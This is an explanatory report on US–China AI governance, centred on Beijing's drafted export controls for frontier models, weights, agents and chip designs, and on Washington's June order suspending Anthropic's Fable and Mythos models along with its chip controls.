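# US–China cooperation on AI governance and Beijing's limits on foreign access to its leading models

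## What does it mean to limit foreign access to an AI model?

Developers in the United States and China build most of the world's strongest artificial intelligence (AI) models, and the two governments compete over the technology while also discussing its dangers. During President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in late September 2026, they agreed to hold an official dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, Xinhua. On October 16, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported. Beijing had agreed to discuss a shared danger, then moved to keep more of its technology at home. Whether these steps conflict depends on what sort of access Beijing limits and what sort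 of cooperation the two governments want.

### Models, weights and compute

The models in question are programs that have learned from very large amounts of text and other data to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. A model's weights are the numbers that hold what it has learned and determine its output for a given input. In the first seven months of 2026, the largest downloadable Chinese model of each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion weights, according to 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese summary of a study by Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Whoever has the weights can run and alter the model, given enough compute (the computing power, mainly from specialised chips, needed to train and run models).

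A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The term has no fixed threshold, and a model that qualifies in spring may no longer qualify by autumn.

*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University study of Chinese AI, describes a range of access, from models that nobody outside the company can use to models that anyone may download. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and everyone else uses the model through the developer's service. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights, run them and modify them. Releasing the weights does not by itself make a model open source in the sense programmers usually mean. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined came with the information about training data that the standard definition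 of open source requires. A company can therefore release a model's weights and still withhold information about how it trained the model.

An export control is a rule that forbids transferring goods or technology abroad or requires a licence to do so. Most export controls are not bans, as the consultant Leonhard Xu points out in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). In the best-known AI example, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful chips and the equipment for making them since October 2022. "Access limits" is a wider term that covers any government rule on which foreigners may use, download, buy or study a model or the technology behind it.

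### Seven routes to a model, and which of them a government can close again

A foreigner can get at a model, or at what lies behind it, in at least seven ways.

| Route | What the foreigner gains | Can anyone withdraw it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Using the developer's app or website | Answers, one conversation at a time | Yes, at once, though some users will disguise where they are |
| Calling an API (application programming interface), a connection through which outside software uses a model on the provider's computers | Answers in bulk, inside the foreigner's own products | Yes, within a day; answers already saved stay saved |
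| Renting a copy that runs in a data centre abroad | Much the same as an API, often with faster service and local legal protection | The customer's access, yes; the weights, only if the developer controls the machines |
| Downloading the weights | The model itself, to run in private, study, adapt or strip of its safeguards | No |
| Obtaining training data or methods | The means to build something similar, given enough compute | No |
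| Hiring the staff | Know-how, including much that nobody has written down | No, though a government can hinder the next departure |
| Buying the company | Weights, data, staff and future models together | A government can block the sale beforehand; undoing it later leaves copies and knowledge behind |

A provider can end a customer's API access within a day, but a customer who has saved enough of the model's answers can still train another model on them. This process, called distillation, gives the second model some, but not all, of the first one's abilities, and the customer still needs the compute to train it. Ending access prevents the customer from collecting more answers but does not remove the ones already saved, so a developer worried about distillation has to detect it while it is happening.

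A company's control over a rented copy of its model depends on who holds the machines. A Chinese company that runs its model in its own data centre in Singapore can delete the weights from there at any time. If it has handed them to a foreign cloud provider, it must rely on the provider to honour their contract. The October draft makes much the same distinction. It would cover running a restricted model on machines abroad, but not API calls, websites, apps or technology that is already public.

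Nobody can recall released weights. The developer can take down the download page or attach a stricter licence to the next version, but copies on other people's computers keep working. Those copies lose value over time, however, because better models usually replace them. In its survey of spring 2026, Hugging Face (2026) put the average time users stay engaged with an open model at about six weeks. A government that stops the release of new weights therefore has little immediate effect on foreign users, but over the following months those who relied on a steady supply of new models are left with old ones.

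### How Chinese companies became the main suppliers of open weights

Such a rule would have mattered little in 2023, when Chinese developers were borrowing from American ones rather than the other way around. *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, a study by the Berlin research institute MERICS, records that they often built on Llama, Meta's open-weight model.

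The change came with R1, a model that the Hangzhou startup DeepSeek released in January 2025 under a licence that let anyone use, modify and redistribute it. The release surprised investors so much that the American chip company Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss in market value of any company in US stock market history. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, R1 appealed to developers because it was free to adapt, fairly cheap to run and good enough for many uses, though not the best model for every purpose.

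Other Chinese companies followed quickly. Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models, went from no releases on Hugging Face in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025. ByteDance and Tencent each published eight to nine times as many as before. Within a year, the leading companies were treating open release as a long-term competitive strategy, according to Hugging Face's *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"*.

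Chinese developers had several reasons to release their models' weights openly. US controls left them short of chips, so they worked on models that need less compute, which suit people who want to run them on their own machines. Researchers gained standing abroad by publishing. Once some companies gave their weights away, others found it hard to charge for theirs. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a feedback effect in which low prices and open weights attract users, whose use helps developers improve the models and attract more users. The Chinese government also supported open release, though Meinhardt and colleagues warned in December 2025 that its support was not guaranteed to continue.

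Price still explains much of the appeal of Chinese models. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai solved 69% of the tasks at an average cost of $3.99 each, while Claude Fable 5, a closed model from the American company Anthropic, solved 70% at $13.41. These figures come from Hugging Face's autumn 2026 study, as summarised by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) in *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). In the same study, the leading open models were two to five months behind comparable closed ones.

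By most counts, Chinese developers now have a large lead in open-weight models. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 leading open language models and found that Chinese developers overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads and American models had 723 million. Among new models adapted from existing ones, the share based on Chinese models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. By August, downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models from Hugging Face had reached about 2.05 billion for the year, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), a notice from CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body. That single-year figure exceeds Lambert and Brand's total for all Chinese developers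 over more than two years, presumably in part because they exclude many kinds of model.

Download counts are an imperfect measure of how widely a model is used. Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files as a download, so automated systems that fetch the same small model repeatedly inflate the numbers, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers adds only one. Among Hugging Face downloads where the model's size is known, 83% are of models with fewer than a billion weights, and 1% are of models with more than 100 billion. Most of the billions of downloads are therefore of small models that no government is likely to care about.

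Usage figures are more informative for large models. Mozilla found that in August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to models from many companies, were open-weight, and seven of those eight were Chinese. The figures exclude people who go directly to OpenAI or Google, so they don't measure AI use as a whole. Mozilla's survey of developers also found that open models reach a working product less often than closed ones, by 12 percentage points, which Mozilla attributes to poor deployment tools.

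Foreign developers nonetheless rely on Chinese weights so much that a cut-off would hurt them. A Korean think tank found that 49.3% of the 1,845 models South Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026 were built on Chinese models, up from 22% in 2025 (Ma, 2026, *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*). In the United States, most of the open models with over 100 billion weights released in the first seven months of 2026 were also adaptations or conversions of Chinese ones. Beijing could therefore disrupt foreign developers' work by withholding its models, which it could not do three years ago, but it would lose influence abroad if it did.

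### The governments and the companies

On the Chinese side, the commerce ministry matters most. It and the science ministry keep the catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires permission, and they issued the October draft jointly, as Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reported. The commerce ministry also takes part in the trade talks with Washington, which included the first session of the AI dialogue shortly before the September summit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The state planner, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), has been linking up the country's data centres since 2021 to make better use of scarce compute. It also houses the office that reviews foreign investments for security risks, which gives it a say when a foreign buyer wants to acquire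 an AI company. The foreign ministry conducts China's wider diplomacy on AI.

This report often mentions four Chinese companies. Alibaba makes the Qwen models and runs a large cloud business. ByteDance owns TikTok and develops its own models. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, makes the GLM series, and DeepSeek makes R1 and its successors.

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House announced the talks as the "Super Intelligence Dialogue"; President Donald Trump dislikes the term "AI". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been one of the dialogue's main public advocates. The Commerce Department writes the export controls on chips and contains the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main body for testing models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google develop the leading American models and keep their strongest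 ones closed, although OpenAI and Google publish the weights of some less capable models.

### Three things that people call cooperation

Talking is the least demanding form of cooperation. Officials exchange views, describe how they test models or warn each other when something has gone wrong, and either side can stop at any time. The September agreement is of this kind. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes texts in which each government promises to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up the incident channel. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. None of this requires a government to let foreigners download anything, so it can go ahead even if a government restricts the export of model weights.

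Shared rules require more of each government because they limit what it or its companies may do. The two countries have already agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. A rule like that can last without anyone checking it, since neither side much wants to hand such decisions to a machine. Rules that would slow a country's AI companies are harder to agree on. In September, when the two countries agreed on the incident channel, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

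Verification, or accepting checks, is the most demanding of the three forms of cooperation. Each side lets the other check whether it is keeping its word, for instance by admitting inspectors to a data centre or handing over a model for testing. The September texts include no such checks. Access limits are also more likely to obstruct verification than the other two forms, because an inspector may need to see weights or methods that an export control keeps inside the country.

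## What has Beijing restricted, and what has it only proposed?

In late October 2026, investors and foreign policy researchers were asking whether China was about to cut off AI exports, according to *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account run by the state broadcaster CCTV. Most of what worried them was not yet law. Beijing had ordered Meta to undo a purchase, tightened its rules on overseas deals and told companies to register certain transfers of technology. It had only proposed requiring licences for its strongest models, and some of the harsher ideas came from private meetings that unnamed people had described to reporters.

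| Step in 2026 | Status |
|---|---|
| April: order to Meta to undo its purchase of Manus | In force, for one deal |
| May: a legal roundtable hears a plan for three tiers of control over open-source AI | Suggestion without legal force |
| Early June: rules on overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology or data | Rules issued |
| Wider travel curbs on leading AI staff | Press report |
| July 7: ministry talks on limiting foreign access to the strongest models | Report from three unnamed sources |
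| July 21: talks on weights, training data and chip designs | Report from two unnamed sources |
| October 16: export controls on 23 AI technologies | Draft |
| October 16: duty to register before exporting any of them | In force |

### Companies and people

Beijing acted most forcefully in April, when the NDRC ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus, an AI startup with Chinese founders. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a July Reuters report published in The Straits Times, describes the order. It also cites three people who said the authorities had opened investigations into possible export control violations by Manus and other AI startups that had moved abroad. The order binds only the parties to that deal, but other founders will have noticed that Beijing can still intervene in the sale of a company that has left China.

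In early June, Beijing followed with general rules that tightened control over overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology, data or national security. These rules affect foreigners who want to buy or fund a Chinese AI company, but simply downloading a Chinese model is not a deal of that kind.

The Straits Times also carried a report that China had expanded its travel curbs to top AI talent at private companies. Such curbs make it harder for foreign employers to recruit engineers and for engineers to attend technical meetings abroad. They are the least documented of the measures in force, and they may not apply to every company or to all of a company's staff.

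### A roundtable and two rounds of leaks

None of those steps applied to the models themselves. The first public hint that Beijing might go further came in May, at a roundtable on open-source AI convened by the Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme People's Court. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, traces the main proposal to Chen Bing of Nankai University. Under Chen's proposal, developers of basic open-source technology would only have to file paperwork. Strategic and frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Developers would in principle withhold technology that bears on national security, or release it only within a tightly controlled circle.

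The proposal attracted so much attention because an official journal of the court published a summary of the discussion, but it was still one scholar's suggestion. Others had made related suggestions. Huang Li, whose research had state funding, called for a list of models whose weights nobody may publish, such as those that could help make components of biological or chemical weapons. Cheung and Wang found in August that tiered control had the support of several prominent academics and had reached a general audience through Yuyuan Tantian, but had not entered legislation.

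On July 7 Reuters reported, citing three people familiar with the talks, that Chinese authorities had held meetings over the previous month to discuss restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The commerce ministry led the meetings, and NDRC officials attended along with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai.

Two of the three sources said that the participants discussed limits on both closed models and more open ones. Only one source said that officials had discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law, and that they had raised the possibility of restricting who can fund Chinese AI startups. Two sources said that the scope was still under discussion and that the limits might apply only to future models. Reuters could not establish how the restrictions would work, or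 whether or when they would take effect. The two agencies and the three companies did not answer its questions.

For closed models, this left unclear whether "restricting access" meant cutting off foreign API customers or only barring companies from placing the weights on machines abroad. Cutting off customers would have immediately ended much of the companies' foreign business, while the narrower rule would have let most of it continue.

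Two weeks later the Financial Times, citing two people involved in the discussions, reported a wider agenda, which Entrepreneur Asia Pacific's *China Weighs Export Curbs on Advanced AI Models and Chip Designs* summarizes in detail. The ministry had asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting transfers of important training data and whether foreigners should be able to download the weights of their most advanced models. It had also sought views on stopping foreign chip companies, including Qualcomm and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, from making or selling advanced chips based on designs from Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance. Foreign purchases of companies that build AI agents, systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks, might also face closer scrutiny.

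The Financial Times reported that the ministry had made no final decision and might add the controls to the next revision of its export catalogue. It was also unclear whether the controls would apply to models already available abroad. Reuters said it could not verify the report. The two news organisations may well have spoken to some of the same people, so the second story is weaker confirmation of the first than it looks.

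Between the two reports, on July 17, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". At the same conference, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body that is supposed to help developing countries gain access to AI. Xi also cautioned that openness needs some restrictions to keep the technology secure, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's summary of an article in The Wire China. It is unclear from this indirect account how much weight he gave that warning.

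Meanwhile, Chinese companies kept releasing their models' weights. The startup Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, on July 16 and put them all online on July 27, a day ahead of schedule. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed the open release of such a capable model.

### The draft of October 16

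In October, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. They released the proposal for public comment as Announcement No. 48, reproduced in Xinhua's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026).

The catalogue dates from 2001, and the ministries had already revised it four times. It has two lists, as China's Ministry of Commerce explained at the last revision in *商务部新闻发言人就调整《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》应询答记者问* (2025). Nobody may export a technology on the prohibited list. A company needs a licence to export one on the restricted list. Companies may freely export any technology on neither list, but must register the contract. For an ordinary restricted item, China's technology-trade regulations have long required two approvals, one before the exporter enters serious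 negotiations with the foreign party and another after they sign but before the contract takes effect.

Across all three fields, the ministries proposed to prohibit 14 technologies and restrict 26. The annex to the announcement sets out the technical thresholds, and Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) explains several of them. The following summary of the main AI items draws on *Beijing's Turn*, Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) and the ministry's own examples.

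| AI technology | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Large models that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, have at least 2 trillion parameters, or rank in the world's top ten | Restricted |
| Models of any size trained on "important data" | Restricted |
| Models of any size trained on "core data" and then offered as a service | Prohibited |
| Advanced agent systems (thresholds include 60 agents working at once and 200 tools) | Restricted |
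| High-performance agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Prohibited |
| AI that helps find software vulnerabilities | Restricted |
| AI that generates and mutates malicious code | Prohibited |
| Design of AI chips at 14 nanometres or below, and advanced chip packaging | Restricted |
| Technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips | Restricted |

"Core data" and "important data" are categories in Chinese data law. Core data is the more sensitive and covers information related to national security, critical parts of the economy and other vital state interests.

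A large model needs to meet only one of the three tests in the first row. Kimi K3 is well over the parameter limit, while the small models that account for most downloads from Hugging Face are far below it. The ministry expects companies could still export the vast majority of AI technologies freely.

The ranking test is harder to apply than the other two. It refers to a model's place on "mainstream public evaluations" at the time of export, but public rankings differ, and a model that nobody outside the company has used doesn't yet appear on any of them. A developer planning a release would have to guess where its model will rank. The test's advantage over a fixed number is that it would stop restricting obsolete models as better ones push them out of the top ten. A model that met the compute or parameter test would stay restricted until the ministries amended the list, which they have promised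 to do as technologies age.

Much of the draft revision to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports covers what it would not restrict. In CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson said the test was whether a restricted technology moves out of China. The draft would therefore not restrict access through APIs, apps and websites, because the model does not move. It would also exempt subscription software and lightweight versions that run on a user's own device. The exemption for public technology covers open-source releases and academic papers.

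Running a restricted model on machines abroad would count as an export. For several kinds of export, however, the ministry proposed automatic licences, under which a company could in most cases export as soon as it had declared what it was doing. The list includes:

- releasing AI technology as open source;
- deploying a model on the company's own cloud abroad, and building and running its own data centres there;
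- having chips manufactured abroad;
- joint research that uses foreign resources;
- work on international standards.

The spokesperson added that members of the World AI Cooperation Organization would get further help with exports needed for training, technology sharing and joint rule-making. This is slightly at odds with the ministry's assurance that the revision is not aimed at any particular country, since non-member countries would not get the extra help.

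The draft confirms much of what leaked in July. The ministry wrote that it had consulted the main companies beforehand, and the controls came through the catalogue, as the Financial Times had expected. But the draft is milder than either report suggested. Foreign users would keep their API access. Officials had discussed whether foreigners should be able to download the most advanced weights, and had also discussed keeping TSMC from making chips to Chinese designs. The draft offers automatic licences both for releasing the weights and for having TSMC make the chips. The announcement doesn't mention a new national security offence or who may fund startups, although a list of technologies wouldn't normally cover either.

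The companies probably contributed to this. The authorities began preparing the draft in the first half of 2026, according to a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian. It spoke to Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, two lawyers at the Dacheng law firm who took part in the consultations. They said that the AI items had changed since a version from some months earlier and that the published text reflected many of the companies' concerns. The commentary comes from a state broadcaster, which has an obvious interest in describing the process as considerate, but the gap between the July reports and the October text also suggests that the companies had some influence.

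### The duty that already applies

One requirement in Announcement No. 48 took effect on the day the ministries published it. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, anyone exporting a technology on the draft list must first register on the commerce ministry's online system. This requirement also covers exports begun but not finished by October 16.

A company has to register if it transfers ownership of the technology abroad or licenses technology in China for use abroad, and in any other case the ministry specifies. It also has to register if a foreign party becomes the technology's owner or actual controller, which would cover a sale like that of Manus. On the form, the company names the exporter and the recipient and states where the technology is going, what it is for and how much the exporter expects to earn. Companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the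 list.

The announcement describes no approval step or waiting period for companies that register. The ministry said registration was meant to help it learn what companies want to export and guard against risks. Legally, then, a company can register and go ahead, even with a technology the ministries propose to prohibit, unless another Chinese rule prevents it. In practice, few Chinese companies would go ahead if an official phoned to object, and the register gives the ministry the information it would need to do that.

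The system has so far allowed open releases. Yuyuan Tantian wrote on October 22 that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had registered and then completed open-source releases and licensing deals abroad. MiniMax made a similar statement to the Hong Kong stock exchange the next day, which is stronger evidence because a listed company can face penalties for misleading investors. The weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 were also public by October 22, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

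The public had until November 15 to comment on the technologies, thresholds and exemptions. Token Runner found neither an amended draft nor a final catalogue on the ministry's pages on October 28, and China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed on November 2. There is no firm evidence of a final catalogue since the consultation closed. The previous revision took about six months to go from draft to final text, so a gap of several weeks would be normal. Companies may get little warning of the final version, because the previous revision took effect the day it was published (China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology, *关于调整发布《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》的公告*, 2025).

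### One model, taken through the draft

Suppose the ministries adopt the draft unchanged, and a company in Hangzhou then trains a new model with 2.5 trillion parameters. The model would be a restricted technology because it exceeds the parameter limit, even if the company used no important or core data to train it.

The company first offers the model to foreigners through an API. It needs no export licence, because the weights stay on servers in China. The position would be less clear if it had trained the model on core data. The spokesperson's exemption for APIs refers to restricted models, and a model trained on core data would be prohibited. The prohibited item also mentions models "offered as a service". A cautious company would conclude that it could not sell API access to such a model abroad, though the ministry hasn't said so explicitly.

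Next, customers in Southeast Asia complain that the service is slow, so the company copies the weights to a data centre in Singapore and now needs a licence. If the machines belong to its own cloud business, it can expect an automatic one. If it gives the weights to a foreign cloud provider, or installs them on the premises of a Singaporean bank, it probably has to apply in the ordinary way and wait for a decision.

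Many arrangements fall between those two. A Chinese company may rent a locked server room from a foreign landlord, or run a data centre through a joint venture with a local partner. The spokesperson referred to a company's "own" cloud and to situations where risks are "relatively controllable", but neither phrase makes clear how such arrangements would be treated. The ministry would exempt lightweight versions on users' devices, so a company could compress its model to run on a laptop and send it to foreign customers without a licence. The spokesperson gave no figure for how much smaller the model would have to be.

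Finally, the company decides to release the weights. It needs a licence for this step too, because the exemption for public technology doesn't cover weights that are not yet public. The licence should be automatic. The ministry's term is "open source", which presumably includes releases of weights alone, since Chinese companies and state media regularly use the term that way. The ministry has not explained whether officials could refuse an automatic licence, and it qualifies its promise of near-immediate export with the word "basically".

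Under the draft, a company could avoid needing a licence to put its model in somebody else's data centre by releasing the weights publicly first. Once the weights are online, the technology is public and outside the controls, so anyone, including the foreign cloud provider, may run the model anywhere. On a plain reading, the draft would therefore restrict companies that share their weights with a few chosen foreigners more than those that release them to everyone, which is odd for a rule meant to stop sensitive technology from spreading. The ministries may close this gap in the final text, or they may accept it because they value open release.

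If the company took the same steps today, it wouldn't need a licence under the draft for any of them. It would have to register before licensing the model to the foreign cloud provider, and DeepSeek and MiniMax have treated open release as something to register too. It is less clear whether the company would have to register before moving the weights to its own machines in Singapore, since ownership wouldn't change and it may not be licensing the model to anyone.

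### How far Beijing limits foreign access today

Beijing already limits access to Chinese AI for buyers, investors and recruiters. It has ordered a foreign company to undo a purchase and tightened control over deals abroad. According to press reports, it also restricts travel by some of the people who build the models.

The October announcement has so far changed very little for people who want to use the models. It still allows foreigners to use Chinese apps and APIs and to download weights, and Chinese companies have continued to release weights since October 16. The models' developers must notify the commerce ministry before some transfers, but the announcement requires nothing of foreign users.

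The draft catalogue would go further by making the release of each new top model depend on a licence, even if officials grant it at once. Catherine Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing is not shutting off the flow of models but is making clear that it can. That is a fair reading of the proposal, but until the catalogue is final, Beijing has only the register and its informal influence over the companies.

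## Why are both governments closing off their strongest models?

Beijing's main public reason for limiting AI exports is to keep dangerous technology away from people who would misuse it. People familiar with the commerce ministry's closed meetings described other worries, including that an American model, Mythos, could be used against China. Washington has acted on similar fears, and its restrictions are older and go further in several ways.

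### What Beijing wants

Preventing misuse is the motive that officials have stated most clearly. When the ministry published the October draft, its spokesperson told reporters that AI that can write and alter malicious code by itself could help someone attack critical infrastructure, defence systems or government networks. According to CCTV News, the spokesperson warned in particular about such technology reaching non-state actors, and said the controls would help keep AI under human control.

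Concern about misuse by criminal hackers explains the proposed ban on malware technology well, but not most of the other AI items, such as chip packaging. The ministry would also grant automatic licences for releasing a large model's weights, after which anyone could strip out its safeguards. If misuse were Beijing's main concern, it would probably restrict those releases first.

The evidence that Beijing fears Mythos comes mainly from unnamed sources. Anthropic designed the model for cybersecurity professionals, and it is very good at finding flaws in software. Two people told Reuters in July that the Chinese authorities were deeply worried about this ability and about Washington using the model against Chinese interests, The Straits Times reported. Chinese state media have publicly voiced similar concerns, as has Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, who said China needs its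 own Mythos.

Keeping Chinese models at home would not protect Chinese computers from an American one, but officials who see Mythos as a weapon may well see a Chinese model with similar abilities the same way, since foreigners could use it to attack Chinese software. Such a model may already exist. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026), a note from a risk-analysis company, rated Z.ai's GLM-5.2 almost as proficient as Mythos at finding vulnerabilities. The draft would restrict AI that helps find vulnerabilities, which fits this explanation, though no Chinese official has publicly given it.

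State media and the experts they quote cite the protection of trade secrets as a motive. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told Global Times that updating the catalogue helps prevent foreigners from "cherry-picking" advanced Chinese technologies. He complained that some countries restrict China's research while forcing it to transfer technology. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) likewise quotes officials and experts as saying the aim is to protect core technologies. This motive explains the controls on chip design and training data better than those on weights, because a company can keep its chip designs and training data secret even after releasing a model openly.

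The evidence that Beijing wants to keep founders, staff and capital at home comes more from its actions than from its statements. It ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus and, according to press reports, widened travel curbs on AI staff. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* reports that two people involved in the ministry's consultations told the Financial Times in July that officials wanted to prevent Western buyers from acquiring China's star startups. *China's Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026*, a guide by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, explains that outbound investment rules in effect since July 1 also apply the technology-export regulations to transfers that form part of an investment abroad. A founder therefore can't avoid those regulations by moving technology into a new foreign subsidiary.

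The idea that Beijing wants something to bargain with is an inference, but there is a precedent. On September 29, 2025, Washington extended its export controls to many companies through a "50 percent ownership rule". Ten days later, China announced controls on rare earths, the metals that many magnets and electronics need. In an essay summarised in Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*, Cui presents the Chinese controls as a response to the American rule. The two governments have since agreed a trade truce that will run until January 10, 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

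A draft with no fixed start date would be useful in talks about extending that truce, because the ministries could delay it, soften it or bring it into force. Automatic licences would also give officials a system they could tighten later. According to China Money Network, former US trade negotiator Wendy Cutler said the draft showed how fragile the truce was and that Washington might retaliate. But the ministry calls the revision routine, and work on it began months before the September summit. Bargaining may have influenced the timing without being the original purpose.

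### What it would cost Chinese companies

Restricting foreign access would hurt the companies that Beijing is trying to protect. Mark Jamison of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, points out that users give developers data and feedback, and that other companies build software around a popular model (*Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, 2026). If a government turns foreign customers away, they go to a competitor and may never come back.

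Chinese developers have more to lose from restricting foreign access than their revenue suggests, because many of their foreign users pay nothing but adapt the weights, write tools for them and train others to use them. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes how Chinese technical frameworks and cloud services may spread along with the models. That can give Chinese companies influence over technical standards without a formal vote. People in the industry reportedly warned regulators about the downsides of tighter controls, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*.

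Exempting APIs avoids much of this cost. A developer earns nothing directly from free downloads of its weights, but it can charge for every API call, and it keeps receiving feedback from users. AsiaOne noted that the exemption could let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while Beijing gained more oversight of technology transfers. The Financial Times's sources had already said in July that overseas customers would keep access to Chinese models and services.

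However, an API cannot always replace weights. A foreign hospital may be unable to send patient records to a server in China, and a university may want to study or modify the model itself. These users depend on the draft's other concession, automatic licences for open release. API customers also depend on the provider, and on whichever government has authority over it, to keep the service running, as customers of two American models found in June.

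### The order on Fable and Mythos

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) quotes that wording from Anthropic's statement; a US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter. Anthropic had released the models only days earlier. According to RANE, the order followed a report from Amazon that researchers had found a way around Mythos 5's safeguards. The administration was also worried that Chinese or Russian military intelligence might misuse American models.

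The order covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees. It did not require a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out. But Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans.

In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a guide for clients, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive an escalation in Washington's use of export controls. The firm advised AI developers to consider whether they need systems to determine their users' nationality. If developers lack such systems, a government that wants to exclude foreigners from an online model may have to exclude everyone.

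The Commerce Department lifted the export restrictions on both models 18 days later, after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Only Fable, which Anthropic sells to the general public, returned to wide use, with new safeguards. A week after the restrictions were lifted, Reuters reported that Mythos was still available only to some "trusted" US organisations. Washington had shown that it could close a model's API to the whole world at short notice and reopen it almost as quickly.

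### The American controls on chips

Washington has restricted chip exports for much longer than model exports. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, traces how the controls grew after the Biden administration issued its first rules on chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. The administration updated those rules a year later, and in 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly.

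The Trump administration partly relaxed the policy in January 2026, when it reopened a route for selling Nvidia's H200, a powerful but not top-of-the-line chip, to China (Institute for Security and Technology, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, 2026). The conditions included giving the US government a share of the revenue and sending the chips through the United States for testing. By May, Washington had reportedly approved about ten Chinese buyers, each for up to 75,000 chips, but Nvidia had delivered none. Fudan University attributes the delay partly to Chinese fears of tampering and partly to Beijing's reluctance to rely on American suppliers.

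In July, while officials were discussing how to restrict foreign access to Chinese models, Beijing was also asking Nvidia to let leading Chinese companies buy a limited batch of H200 chips to relieve a shortage, according to China AI Dispatch's *The Silicon Curtain*.

Chinese companies could also rent American chips that they could not buy. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that Chinese companies were using foreign cloud services to get around the chip controls. A developer in Beijing could train a model in a Malaysian data centre without importing any hardware.

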